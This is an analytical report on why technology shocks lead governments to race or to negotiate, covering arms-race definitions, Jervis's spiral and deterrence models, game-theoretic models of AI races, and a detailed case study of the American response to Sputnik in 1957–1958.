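# Why some technology shocks produce racing and others produce negotiation

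## What counts as a technology shock, a race and a negotiation

A technology shock is a sudden event that changes what governments believe a technology, or a rival, can do. It can be a satellite launch, the discovery of a weapon, an accident or the release of new software. Some governments have responded by speeding up their own programmes, and others by opening talks with the rival that alarmed them.

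The United States and the Soviet Union raced and then negotiated within six years. In October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Congress began hearings the next month, and in July 1958 President Eisenhower signed the law that created NASA. According to NASA, the launch "galvanized" the United States because it implied that the Soviets were ahead in missiles. In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and the two countries came closer to nuclear war than at any other time in the Cold War. Afterwards, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, they set up a direct "hotline" between the White House and the Kremlin and took their first steps towards a treaty limiting nuclear tests.

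The rivalry alone cannot explain the difference, since it was the same rivalry both times. In *The Initiation and Termination of Enduring Rivalries*, Goertz and Diehl (1995) proposed that large political shocks, such as world wars and territorial changes, accompany both the start and the end of long-running conflicts between states. If that is right, a shock makes a relationship easier to change, but the direction of the change depends on something else about the shock or its setting.

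### Capability shocks and shared-danger shocks

One possible way to distinguish technology shocks is by what they reveal. A capability shock mainly shows what a rival can do. Sputnik is the standard example. It hurt nobody, but American officials learned from it that Soviet rockets were better than they had thought. A shared-danger shock mainly shows a harm that both sides could suffer, whoever causes it. A reactor accident that spreads fallout across borders would be an example.

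Real events often reveal both a rival's capability and a shared danger. The photographs from Cuba showed a Soviet capability, but over the next two weeks both governments saw how easily they could misread each other and end up in a war neither wanted. Classifying the crisis as a shared danger because it ended in agreements would make the claim that shared danger leads to agreements true by definition. The classification therefore has to be based on what officials learned and said before they chose a response.

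### Why "racing" and not "arms race"

"Arms race" has a fairly strict meaning in the study of war. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) sets out an influential definition from a 1979 article by the political scientist Michael Wallace. Two or more states must show "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth" in military spending, driven by military competition between them rather than by unrelated domestic causes. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities, and their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 20 to 25.

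Wallace smoothed each state's rate of arms growth and multiplied the two rates together, so his index is high only when both states are arming fast simultaneously, and close to zero when one stands still. By this measure, 28 disputes in his data followed an arms race, and 23 of them escalated to war. Of the other 71, only 3 did. Sample (1997) reports in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* that critics faulted both the index and the choice of disputes, so the figures are a better guide to what Wallace meant by a race than to how dangerous races are.

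Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that military competition in AI fails this test. He points out that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a weapon, and that most of the money going into it is private and has nothing to do with arms. He grants that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions of comparable strength and interdependent policy, but the case fails on spending. One estimate put American defence research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget.

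That number is now badly out of date. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for a single office that works on autonomous systems, up from $225.9 million the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Not all of that is for AI, and Congress may not approve the full amount. But the sum is more than 3 per cent of the whole $1.5 trillion request, which makes Scharre's 2021 verdict of "nowhere near large enough" harder to defend.

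Wallace's test, however, uses total military spending by both sides, and its result has changed less. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) found that Chinese military spending rose by 7.4 per cent in real terms in 2025, while American spending fell by 7.5 per cent. The American fall came mainly from a sharp cut in military aid to other countries, so it is weak evidence about attitudes to China. But Chinese spending also grew faster over the longer run, by 62 per cent between 2016 and 2025, compared with 11 per cent for American spending. China's growth averaged about 5.5 per cent a year, which is just above Wallace's normal range.

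The $1.5 trillion request for the 2027 fiscal year could have changed the American picture, as it was 42 per cent larger than the current budget. But Rainey (2026) reported in *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request* that by late October officials were working on a plan nearer $1.1 trillion. A month later the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee expected a total closer to $1 trillion (Beinart, 2026, *Coons*). Either figure would leave the budget roughly where it is. The motives are also mixed. According to Rainey, the request was meant partly to replace weapons the United States used in its war with Iran. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the threats behind the committee's own recommendation.

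By the strict definition, the United States and China were not in an arms race in 2025 and probably will not be in one in 2027. But that definition also leaves out much of what governments do after a technology shock. It would exclude NASA's budget, because NASA was a civilian agency, and export controls, which deny technology to a rival but barely show up in a defence budget. It is also hard to apply to AI because, as Scharre himself points out, nobody can count AI systems the way they count ships or ballistic missiles.

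A definition that requires two competitors also misses the state that races alone. The scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb during the Second World War did so mostly because they feared a German one. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942. The Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, absorbed 0.4 per cent of American GDP in 1944. Wallace's index would not count this as a race, because only one side was running a crash programme, but it is a central case for understanding how governments respond to alarming news about a rival.

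"Racing" here therefore means, more broadly, starting or speeding up programmes, or denying technology to a rival, mainly to get or stay ahead of that rival. One state can race even if its rival does not. Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma" for the situation in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. That term describes the situation well, but it is less useful for describing what a particular government did in a particular year, which is what this report has to compare across cases.

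If "race" is defined broadly, it is easy to see races where there may be none. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) leaves open whether the current military build-up in AI is an arms race or ordinary modernisation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, consider it "far from clear" that the United States and China are racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if the two were racing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger claim, that the race between the two countries began as a fiction promoted almost entirely by people in the West.

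These definitions matter because calling a competition a race may change how states behave. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold, and Scharre worries that militaries that believe they are in a race will skimp on testing. A new programme therefore counts as racing only if officials justified it by pointing to a rival and it came soon after the shock. It is not enough that the rival has something similar.

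### The outcome scale

The same scale applies to every case, with one entry for racing and three levels of negotiation. Negotiation means official talks with the rival about managing or limiting the technology.

| Outcome | What has to happen within about two years of the shock |
|---|---|
| Racing | A government starts a programme, raises spending or denies technology to the rival, and gives the rival as the reason |
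| Negotiation, level 1 | Officials of the two sides hold talks about the technology or its dangers |
| Negotiation, level 2 | The two sides agree on a communication channel or a shared statement |
| Negotiation, level 3 | The two sides accept binding limits |

Sputnik counts as producing racing well within the two-year window, since the law creating NASA took less than ten months. The hotline belongs at level 2 and the 1963 test ban treaty at level 3. The two-year limit is a compromise. Governments need at least one budget cycle to start anything large, and treaties take time to draft, but a longer window includes more events that could also explain the response. Some slow agreements will fall outside the window, and those delays are worth explaining.

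Racing and negotiation have separate entries because one shock can produce both. A government may fund a crash programme in the same year that it opens talks, and may even see the programme as a way to strengthen its bargaining position. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended such a combination in 2024. According to Rendall and colleagues, he proposed that the United States compete fiercely for superintelligence and then use its lead to oversee an international safety regime. A scale that forced a choice between racing and negotiation could not describe this plan. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the plan would work, partly because it assumes that China would not attack first.

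The scale scores governments, not companies. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees two AI races under way, one among a handful of firms and one between two superpowers. The cases include rivalry between firms where it shapes what governments do, but the scale does not score that rivalry on its own.

The entry for racing is weak because it relies on the reasons officials give. A department that has wanted a new rocket for years will cite the Soviets once they are in the news. Timing and records of what the department requested before the shock can help show whether the stated reason is the real one, but neither is conclusive.

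### Four features that may push states towards racing

The cases test four hypotheses about what leads governments to race rather than negotiate. Each hypothesis comes with the kind of evidence that would count against it.

A technology shock may reveal a rival's capability rather than a shared harm. A government can try to catch up with a rival, but it usually needs the rival's help to reduce a danger to both. A shared-danger shock after which states raced and did not talk would be evidence against this explanation, as would a capability shock that led to binding limits within two years.

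*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build AI as capable as people across most tasks, in which the winner takes nearly everything. In the model, a limited disaster, or "warning shot", mostly fails to persuade competitors to slow down, as many people hope it would. A catastrophe harms the leader and the follower equally, so the harm cancels out when a competitor compares the two positions. Everyone's prospects look worse, but coming second is no more attractive. A disaster can even speed up the race, because a competitor that believes its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's has more reason to hurry as the stakes rise. Only a change in the payoffs, such as enforceable liability for the damage, alters the result.

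History doesn't fit the model neatly. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) observes that it took a world war to create the League of Nations and another to create the United Nations, which suggests that catastrophe can make new international institutions possible. It also notes that action on climate change remains difficult even though scientists largely agree on the danger.

Ambiguous intelligence may also contribute to racing, because leaders who cannot tell how far ahead a rival is may plan for the worst. Evidence that governments with an accurate picture race just as hard would count against this hypothesis. A rival's progress in AI seems hard to judge. Missy Cummings, an engineer cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, has argued that advances in AI are relatively easy to fake and that a pretence could lead other countries to chase abilities nobody has. Intelligence about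 a rival's technology is almost always somewhat ambiguous, so the presence of ambiguity cannot explain why only some shocks produce racing. The test must instead compare cases by how much officials knew when they decided.

A third possibility is that alarm wins people votes, budgets or contracts at home. Where it does, some people will be tempted into threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China in AI back to 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and a think tank soon compared the contest to the space race in a sponsored magazine article. Booz Allen had something to sell, but the Chinese plan was real, and a motive for exaggeration does not show that anyone exaggerated. The hypothesis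 would be weaker if states raced when nobody stood to gain from the alarm, or negotiated when some people stood to gain a lot from it.

Finally, officials may have no cooperative proposal ready. A proposal counts as ready only if it is a worked-out plan that the people deciding already know when the shock comes, because after almost any agreement somebody can find an earlier memo that resembles it. Having a plan ready matters mostly because attention fades within months, and a treaty is hard to write from nothing in that time. It would count against this explanation if two governments did write one from nothing, or if a good plan was ready but went unused while a race began.

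### The choice of cases

The eight episodes are Sputnik, the supposed missile gap of 1957 to 1961, the Cuban Missile Crisis, the space race up to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project of the 1980s, the war scare of 1983, the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and the AI shocks of 2026. They include races, agreements and mixtures of both. They are useful for tracing how a decision came about because most have a reasonable record of what officials thought at the time, but they are not a fair sample.

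The sample of eight cases is small, and the cases overlap. The United States is a party to all eight and the Soviet Union to five, three of which grew out of the same rocket programmes. The cases are also all famous, and events tend to become famous by changing something, so a sudden advance that alarmed a few experts but led no government to act is unlikely to be on anyone's list. Old cases are also imperfect guides to new ones. CSIS's *Tech-Politik*, for which the Washington think tank consulted five historians, finds no perfect analogy for the present competition between the United States and China.

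## How governments read a rival's technological leap

A government that learns of a rival's technological leap knows more about the rival's capabilities but often little more about its intentions. It has to guess at those, and a wrong guess in either direction can be harmful. The American political scientist Robert Jervis gives the best-known account of the two main guesses in the third chapter of his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*.

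### The spiral and deterrence models

In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe. One builds weapons or makes threats to protect itself, which frightens the other into doing the same. The first state takes this as proof of hostility and builds more. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, an MIT course handout on Jervis's chapter, describes how two states with only minor differences can end up at war in this way. They mistakenly expect punishment to make a frightened rival behave better. If the model applies, conciliation is safer than threats.

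In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and knows that the other side only wants to keep what it has. It therefore sees a concession as weakness and demands more. It may also dismiss later warnings that are meant seriously, and so end up in a war it did not intend. In this model, firmness is safer than appeasement. *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (Glaser 1992) lists two further assumptions behind the model: the two sides have few interests in common, and a state that backs down on one issue loses credibility on others.

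The spiral and deterrence models conflict less than they seem to. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, argues that people who quarrel over them mostly disagree about what the rival wants. An American official in the 1950s could accept both that threats provoke frightened states and that concessions embolden greedy ones, and would still have to decide which kind the Soviet Union was. Jervis associates the spiral model with the First World War and the deterrence model with the Second, although he thinks neither war fits its model closely. He thinks that if Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought him sooner, when they could have won more easily.

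A spiral can occur without a misunderstanding. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. Germany therefore had reason to worry about the fleet whatever Britain intended, which is the security dilemma in its pure form.

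In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera faults Jervis for not separating tragic spirals from blunders. In a tragic spiral, a state knows that its weapons will alarm others but sees no other way to be safe. In one kind of blunder, it wrongly believes that threats make others give in. In another, it does not notice that it has harmed the other side's interests. This happened in 1950, when American troops advanced towards China's border and Washington did not realise that Beijing considered it vital to keep them away. Better knowledge of the rival could prevent both blunders but would do little to prevent a tragic spiral.

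### Why the same leap supports both readings

A new missile is useful both to a state that plans an attack and to one that fears an attack. Either may rush to build it, so a crash programme doesn't reveal the motive. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, concludes that behaviour alone rarely shows whether a state acts from hope of gain or fear of loss. If motives were easy to infer from behaviour, governments would recognise a security dilemma when they were in one. He expected historians to keep disagreeing about the Cold War even with the archives open.

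Officials often interpret a rival's ambiguous actions on the assumption that their own peaceful intentions are obvious. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, told the Senate that NATO was aimed only at aggressors, and that any nation that felt threatened by it should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". By this reasoning, a Soviet build-up in response to NATO could only be evidence of Soviet aggression. Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception* finds that leaders generally know other states' intentions are hard to judge but believe their own are clear, so they seldom consider how their own actions look to a rival.

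The same belief makes an arms build-up look like an inexpensive precaution. Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defense, once reasoned that if Americans were unsure of Soviet intentions, they should build up their arms. If the Soviets were aggressive, the arms would be needed, and if not, the only loss would be money. In the spiral model, the loss is much larger because the build-up could create the hostility it was meant to prevent.

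Jervis thinks that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because people notice dramatic events. New weapons and crises attract attention, while cooperative acts can go almost unnoticed, as the Soviet withdrawal from Finland did after the Second World War. If he is right, a technology shock is the kind of evidence most likely to mislead, because it is dramatic and usually involves a weapon or something close to one.

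Although governments are biased towards suspicion, some rivals are dangerous. Jervis argues that the escalating threats between Japan and the United States in the 1930s, which look like a spiral, mostly revealed a real conflict over China. British governments in the same decade made the opposite error to Acheson's, treating Hitler as an insecure leader with limited grievances, partly because of how they understood the origins of the First World War.

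Jervis advises governments to choose policies that will not fail disastrously if their guess about the rival is wrong. Such policies show firmness and a willingness to fight, but also reassure the rival and take its interests seriously. He admitted in 1988 that neither officials nor scholars had worked out how to do this.

### Defensive weapons and types of rival

Jervis argued in 1978 that two conditions ease the security dilemma. When defence has the advantage over attack, a state can protect itself without matching everything its neighbour builds. When defensive forces look different from offensive ones, a state can arm for its own protection without appearing to prepare an invasion. The danger is greatest when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell the two kinds of force apart.

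Many new technologies make it hard for a government to tell whether a rival is preparing to attack. A rocket that can lift a satellite can also carry a warhead, and software that finds security flaws can help either to fix them or to exploit them. It is also often unclear for years whether a new technology favors attack or defense, because nobody has yet fought with it.

Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that even an advantage for defence can make motives hard to read. It encourages every state to buy defensive forces, whatever its intentions, so these purchases reveal nothing about motives and a peaceful state has to make large concessions to show that it is peaceful. In his account, states can safely reveal their motives only when offensive and defensive forces can be told apart and neither attack nor defence has the advantage.

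Glaser refined the analysis of a rival's motives by treating greed (a wish to expand for reasons other than security) and insecurity as separate traits. This gives four types of rival: greedy, insecure, both or neither.

| | Greedy | Not greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Secure** | The deterrence model applies, and firmness works best | There is little reason to compete |
| **Insecure** | Neither model fits | The spiral model applies, and reassurance works best |

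A rival that is both insecure and greedy is hard to deal with, because threats that restrain its greed also add to its fear, and concessions that calm its fear also reward its greed. Glaser tends to favour forces that can stop an attack without threatening one, though he does not rule out offensive forces in all circumstances. He also points out that a state's military policy can change which faction is in charge of a rival government. A crash programme may therefore do harm even if the rival's leaders understand it correctly, because it may strengthen officials who already wanted to race.

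### A worked example

A simple game shows how a state might move from restraint to racing and back. Jervis borrowed its structure from Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. Hunters who work together catch a stag, which they all prefer, but if one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Jervis only ranked the outcomes, so the numbers here are invented to illustrate what each combination of choices is worth to the state.

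| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 4, racing while its rival restrains at 3, both sides racing at 2, and restraint while its rival races at 0. If it believes its rival will restrain with probability p, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good as racing when p is at least 2/3. A state that likes mutual restraint best will still race if it thinks the probability is lower than that.

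Suppose a state starts with p, its estimate of the probability that its rival is restraining itself, at 0.7, and so restrains itself too. Its satellites then photograph a large new test site. The chance of such a sighting is 60 per cent if the rival is racing and 40 per cent if it is not, since restrained states also run tests. By Bayes' rule, p falls to (0.7 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6), or about 0.61. That is below the 2/3 needed for restraint, so the state races, although it still thinks the rival is probably restraining itself.

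The sighting changes the state's decision only because p was already close to the threshold of 2/3. If p had started at 0.8, it would have fallen to about 0.73 and the state would have carried on as before. Evidence this weak changes the decision only for states that start with p between 2/3 and 3/4. Clear evidence of a racing rival would lower p much further, which complicates the idea that ambiguous intelligence causes racing.

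Ambiguity becomes dangerous when a state has a lot to lose by trusting wrongly. If restraining alone were worth 1 instead of 0, the threshold would drop to 1/2 and the same photograph would change nothing. Jervis considers this fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the security dilemma. It was also central to the American argument over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents believed the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would make catastrophe "all but certain".

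A shared danger lowers the threshold. If racing by either side harms both sides by an amount h, perhaps because rushed technology causes accidents that cross borders, then every outcome except mutual restraint gets worse by h, and the threshold becomes 2/(3 + h). When h is 1, the threshold is 1/2, so the state with p at 0.61 now restrains, even though it has learned nothing reassuring about its rival.

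The shared harm affects the state's decision only because the state can help avoid it, which is possible only if the rival holds back. If the rival races, the harm occurs whatever the state does. A harm that occurred regardless of anyone's choices would lower all four payoffs equally and leave the threshold at 2/3. Similar reasoning underlies the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where a disaster fails to slow the race.

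A large enough prize can cancel the effect of a shared danger. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the state would rather win than share, and the threshold for restraint becomes 2/(1 + h). Without any shared harm, the threshold is 2, which no probability can reach, so the state races even if it is certain that the rival will not, as in the prisoner's dilemma. With h at 1, the threshold is 1, and the state races if it has any doubt that the rival will restrain. The state with p at 0.61 would restrain only if h were at least about 2.3, more than half the value of mutual restraint.

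A government may also have domestic reasons to race. Jervis observes that cooperation is especially hard when a military-industrial complex makes arms attractive for their own sake, and the prospect of votes or contracts could make racing more attractive in the same way. An analysis of each case therefore has to weigh both the shared danger and the domestic rewards.

The example assumes that each side chooses once, without talking, and cannot race and negotiate at the same time. Real governments can inspect each other, or divide a large bargain into small steps so that cheating on any one of them does little harm. Jervis thinks both methods make cooperation more likely, and a proposal prepared in advance could include them. The example also assumes that the rival never reacts to what the state does, so it shows only how a spiral starts.

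If the harm were a war that happened only when both sides raced, and winning alone were still the best outcome, a large enough harm would turn the game into Chicken, with each side trying to convince the other that it would never back down. A shared danger could therefore produce threats as well as restraint.

Officials may not consider all four outcomes. In 1903 a British army memo weighed building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, and it favoured building. Jervis notes that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build one.

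### Races for risky technologies

In the game, the state is unsure only whether its rival is racing. Once a race is under way, it also matters how far ahead each side is and who knows it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem for teams competing to create the first very powerful AI.

Each team in the model has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works. If the system fails, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everyone. Winning safely is worth 1. A safe victory by another team is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams, so at maximum enmity a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

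Armstrong and colleagues conclude in their abstract that danger increases as teams know more about one another, but their detailed results are more mixed. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is one in three if each team knows only its own capability, and about 42 per cent if each knows both. But if enmity is halved and capabilities range only from 0 to 0.5, the risk is about 78 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and about 67 per cent when each knows both.

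Which teams take risks depends on what they know about each other. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. When every team's capability is public, a strong team will also take risks if the runner-up is close behind.

In that model the highest score always wins, which is unrealistic for research. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A parameter called decisiveness controls how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. When it is zero, both states are equally likely to win, and as it grows, the model approaches the earlier one. Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because giving up a little safety then raises a state's chance of winning by more.

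In this model, public knowledge can reduce competition by showing states that they are far apart, since the leader can be careful and still probably win, while the laggard has little to gain from taking risks. But it can also show states that they are close, which leads them to take more risks to get ahead. This second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is high. In one simulation with high enmity, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous condition at a decisiveness of about 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 gives roughly a 65 per cent chance of winning.

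However, in an earlier model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, as Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise it, a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with one historical example for each combination of gap and knowledge. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme, so its rivals did not know the extent of the threat and did not race to answer it. Most countries without nuclear weapons can see how far behind they are and have stayed out of the contest. The two dangerous examples are the space race, which was public and close, and the American missile build-up of the late 1950s, when officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead.

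One example per combination is weak evidence, and the cases fit loosely. Fear of international retaliation also helps explain why most countries have not sought nuclear weapons. The number of missiles a country builds does not measure how much it compromises on safety.

The atomic bomb is a better illustration of decisiveness, because how decisive it seemed changed during the project. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 American and British officials were much more confident that a bomb was feasible. Secrecy and spending increased, although growing confidence cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States had also entered the war. In 1945 the first test went ahead even though some physicists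 still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Albert Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to act, later said that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that Germany would fail.

Both models assume a race in which each side's resources are fixed and nobody can stay out, so the results concern how recklessly states race, not whether they start. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that real governments decide what to reveal and what to steal. Soviet spying, for example, probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two.

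The models suggest that better intelligence may not always reduce racing. It should help most when it shows a frightened government that its rival is well behind or has little hostile intent. When the two sides are nearly level and a small lead could decide the outcome, accurate intelligence may make both less careful. Any comparison of the historical cases therefore has to consider how close the two sides believed the race was, as well as how much their officials knew.

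## Sputnik, 1957–1958

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, a polished metal sphere 22 inches across that weighed 184 pounds. It circled the earth about every hour and a half, sending out radio beeps. Sputnik 2 followed on 3 November, weighing about 1,120 pounds and carrying a dog named Laika. Both superpowers had promised to launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, an eighteen-month programme of international research that ran until the end of 1958. Most Americans had assumed theirs would go up first.

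Much of the worry in the United States was about the R-7 rocket rather than the satellites it carried. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 18,000 miles an hour, and a rocket that can give it that speed can also send a bomb to another continent. The Soviet Union had announced in August 1957 that it had tested an intercontinental missile, but no foreigners had seen the test, and some American officials doubted it. Sputnik made the claim harder to doubt, and the heavier Sputnik 2 made it harder still. According to *Eisenhower for Our Time* (2024), a history of Eisenhower's presidency, launching Sputnik 2 required at least 500,000 pounds of thrust, enough to send a missile 5,000 miles.

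A satellite launch does not show that a rocket can deliver a warhead, which has to survive re-entry and land near its target. Eisenhower (1957), in *The President's News Conference*, told reporters on 9 October that without knowing how accurate Soviet rockets were, "you know nothing at all about their usefulness in warfare". The R-7 was so powerful partly because Soviet engineers could not yet make their instruments small and light, and their guidance systems lagged behind American ones. NASA notes that the Soviet Union eventually deployed only four R-7s as missiles and soon withdrew them because they took too long to prepare for launch and were easy to attack.

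### Eisenhower's reasons for calm

The launch did not surprise the American government. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told the National Security Council on 10 October that his analysts had estimated a year earlier that the Soviets could orbit a satellite at any time after November 1957 (National Security Council, 1957). The launch came only a month before that.

Eisenhower had better information about Soviet missiles than his critics did. Since 1956, American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union from 70,000 feet. The pictures showed that Soviet missiles were still in early testing and that nobody was preparing to deploy them. Eisenhower concluded that the Soviets were at most a few months ahead and that American bombers could still deter an attack. Dulles suggested telling the public about the photographs, but Eisenhower refused because he did not want to endanger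 the flights.

Sputnik helped the United States with a legal problem. The air force was developing a spy satellite, and nobody knew whether a country could legally object to one passing overhead. The Soviet Union had protested when American balloons crossed its territory, but when its own satellite flew over almost every country, none complained. According to NASA, Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, told Eisenhower on 8 October that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally".

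Quarles told Eisenhower that the army could have launched a satellite a year or more before. In September 1956 an army rocket had climbed 682 miles, carrying sand in its nose cone. The administration had given the satellite project to the navy, with its new and untried Vanguard rocket, so that the project would not interfere with work on missiles. Eisenhower told the National Security Council that he had a good plan and would stick to it. But two days earlier he had asked for an army rocket as a backup, and he admitted to reporters that Sputnik proved the Soviets had "a very powerful thrust in their rocketry".

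### What Americans thought at the time

Launius writes in *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age* that only the word "hysteria" begins to describe the American mood the day after the launch. Polls from the time showed a milder reaction. Two social psychologists, Donald Michael and Raymond Bauer, discussed those polls a year later at a meeting recorded in *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958).

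Michael concluded that if there was any trauma over Sputnik, it was in Washington and not among the general public. In an Opinion Research Corporation poll, 13 per cent thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind, 36 per cent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 per cent thought it was at least level. In a Minnesota poll, 65 per cent believed that the United States could send up its own satellite within 30 days. Half of the people Gallup polled in Washington and Chicago saw Sputnik as a blow to American prestige, but 60 per cent expected the next great advance to be American.

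Some of these polls covered only a city or a state, and the results do not show that people were indifferent. About half of the Opinion Research sample thought the Soviets were ahead. Alarm may have grown with time. By early 1958, according to American Heritage's *Ike Shrugged Off Sputnik* (2017), more than a third of Americans thought that Soviet rockets could destroy most of their cities within hours. By then they had lived through Sputnik 2, an American launch failure and months of speeches about the danger, so their fear cannot be attributed to the first satellite alone.

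Eisenhower's approval rating fell from 79 per cent in January 1957 to 57 per cent in November. Besides Sputnik, possible causes included the weak economy and his decision to send troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, to enforce school desegregation. The pollster Claude Robinson, who surveyed opinion in the days after the launch, concluded that the decline had begun in the summer and that Sputnik had not added to it.

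### How the race began

Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, did more than anyone else to turn the launch into a race. *Time* wrote that he had been "trumpeting economy only last summer". George Reedy, one of his senior aides, recalls in NASA's *Legislative Origins of the National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* (1998) ignoring Sputnik for about two weeks. Then Charles Brewton, a former Senate aide, visited Reedy in Texas and argued that the issue could "clobber the Republicans" and elect Johnson president. Reedy sat up most of the night reading, and on 17 October he wrote Johnson a long memo.

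McDougall's *Shooting the Moon* quotes a memo, presumably this one, in which an aide promised that the issue would "blast the Republicans out of the water" if Johnson handled it well. Reedy seems to have believed in the cause too. In passages quoted in The Space Review's *LBJ's Space Race*, he told Johnson that a race for control of the universe had started and that good politics and statesmanship were for once "as close to each other as a hand in a glove".

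The memo may not have been decisive. Reedy, speaking 35 years later, remembered Johnson as reluctant at first, but another aide, Glen Wilson, remembered Johnson planning an inquiry on the night of the launch.

Johnson opened hearings on 25 November in a subcommittee he chaired. Senator Stuart Symington, another likely candidate for the 1960 Democratic nomination, had wanted the full Armed Services Committee to investigate. On 7 January 1958 Johnson told Democratic senators that the winners of the race for space would be "masters of infinity", with total control over the earth. He complained that the administration had judged the importance of space by the annual budget.

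The administration had meanwhile damaged its own case by inviting the press to watch a Vanguard launch on 6 December. The navy had not planned a serious attempt at orbit until its seventh test flight, but after two Sputniks the newspapers treated this early test as the American reply. The rocket rose about four feet, fell back and exploded in front of television cameras. The army's backup put the first American satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit on 31 January, less than four months after Sputnik.

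Pressure for new programmes continued after that success. Defence spending rose by about $2 billion in response to Sputnik, Democratic charges about missiles, and the Gaither Report, a secret study of American vulnerability that leaked in December. In February 1958 the Pentagon put all military space work under the new Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), partly to stop the armed services from competing with one another.

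Eisenhower wanted to leave all space work with the Pentagon. "I don't think we have an enemy on the moon!" he told Republican leaders on 4 February. James Killian, whom he had made his science adviser after Sputnik, thought a civilian agency should run the non-military part. Within a month Killian persuaded him to build one out of an aviation research body founded in 1915. Eisenhower sent Congress a proposal for NASA on 2 April. To speed the bill along, he gave in to Johnson's demand for a council to advise the president on space, and both houses passed the final version unanimously in July.

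The National Defense Education Act, which paid for science, mathematics and foreign language teaching, is a weaker example of racing than NASA. Marion Folsom, the cabinet member responsible for education, recalled that he and Eisenhower had turned to science teaching before Sputnik, because a dispute over desegregation had blocked their plan to build classrooms. Sputnik made it easier to win support for the new plan. Eisenhower proposed the act on 27 January 1958 as a four-year programme costing $1.6 billion. Congress replaced his 10,000 scholarships a year with loans and passed the final version by 66 votes to 15 in the Senate and 212 to 85 in the House. He signed it on 2 September.

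### Khrushchev's use of Sputnik

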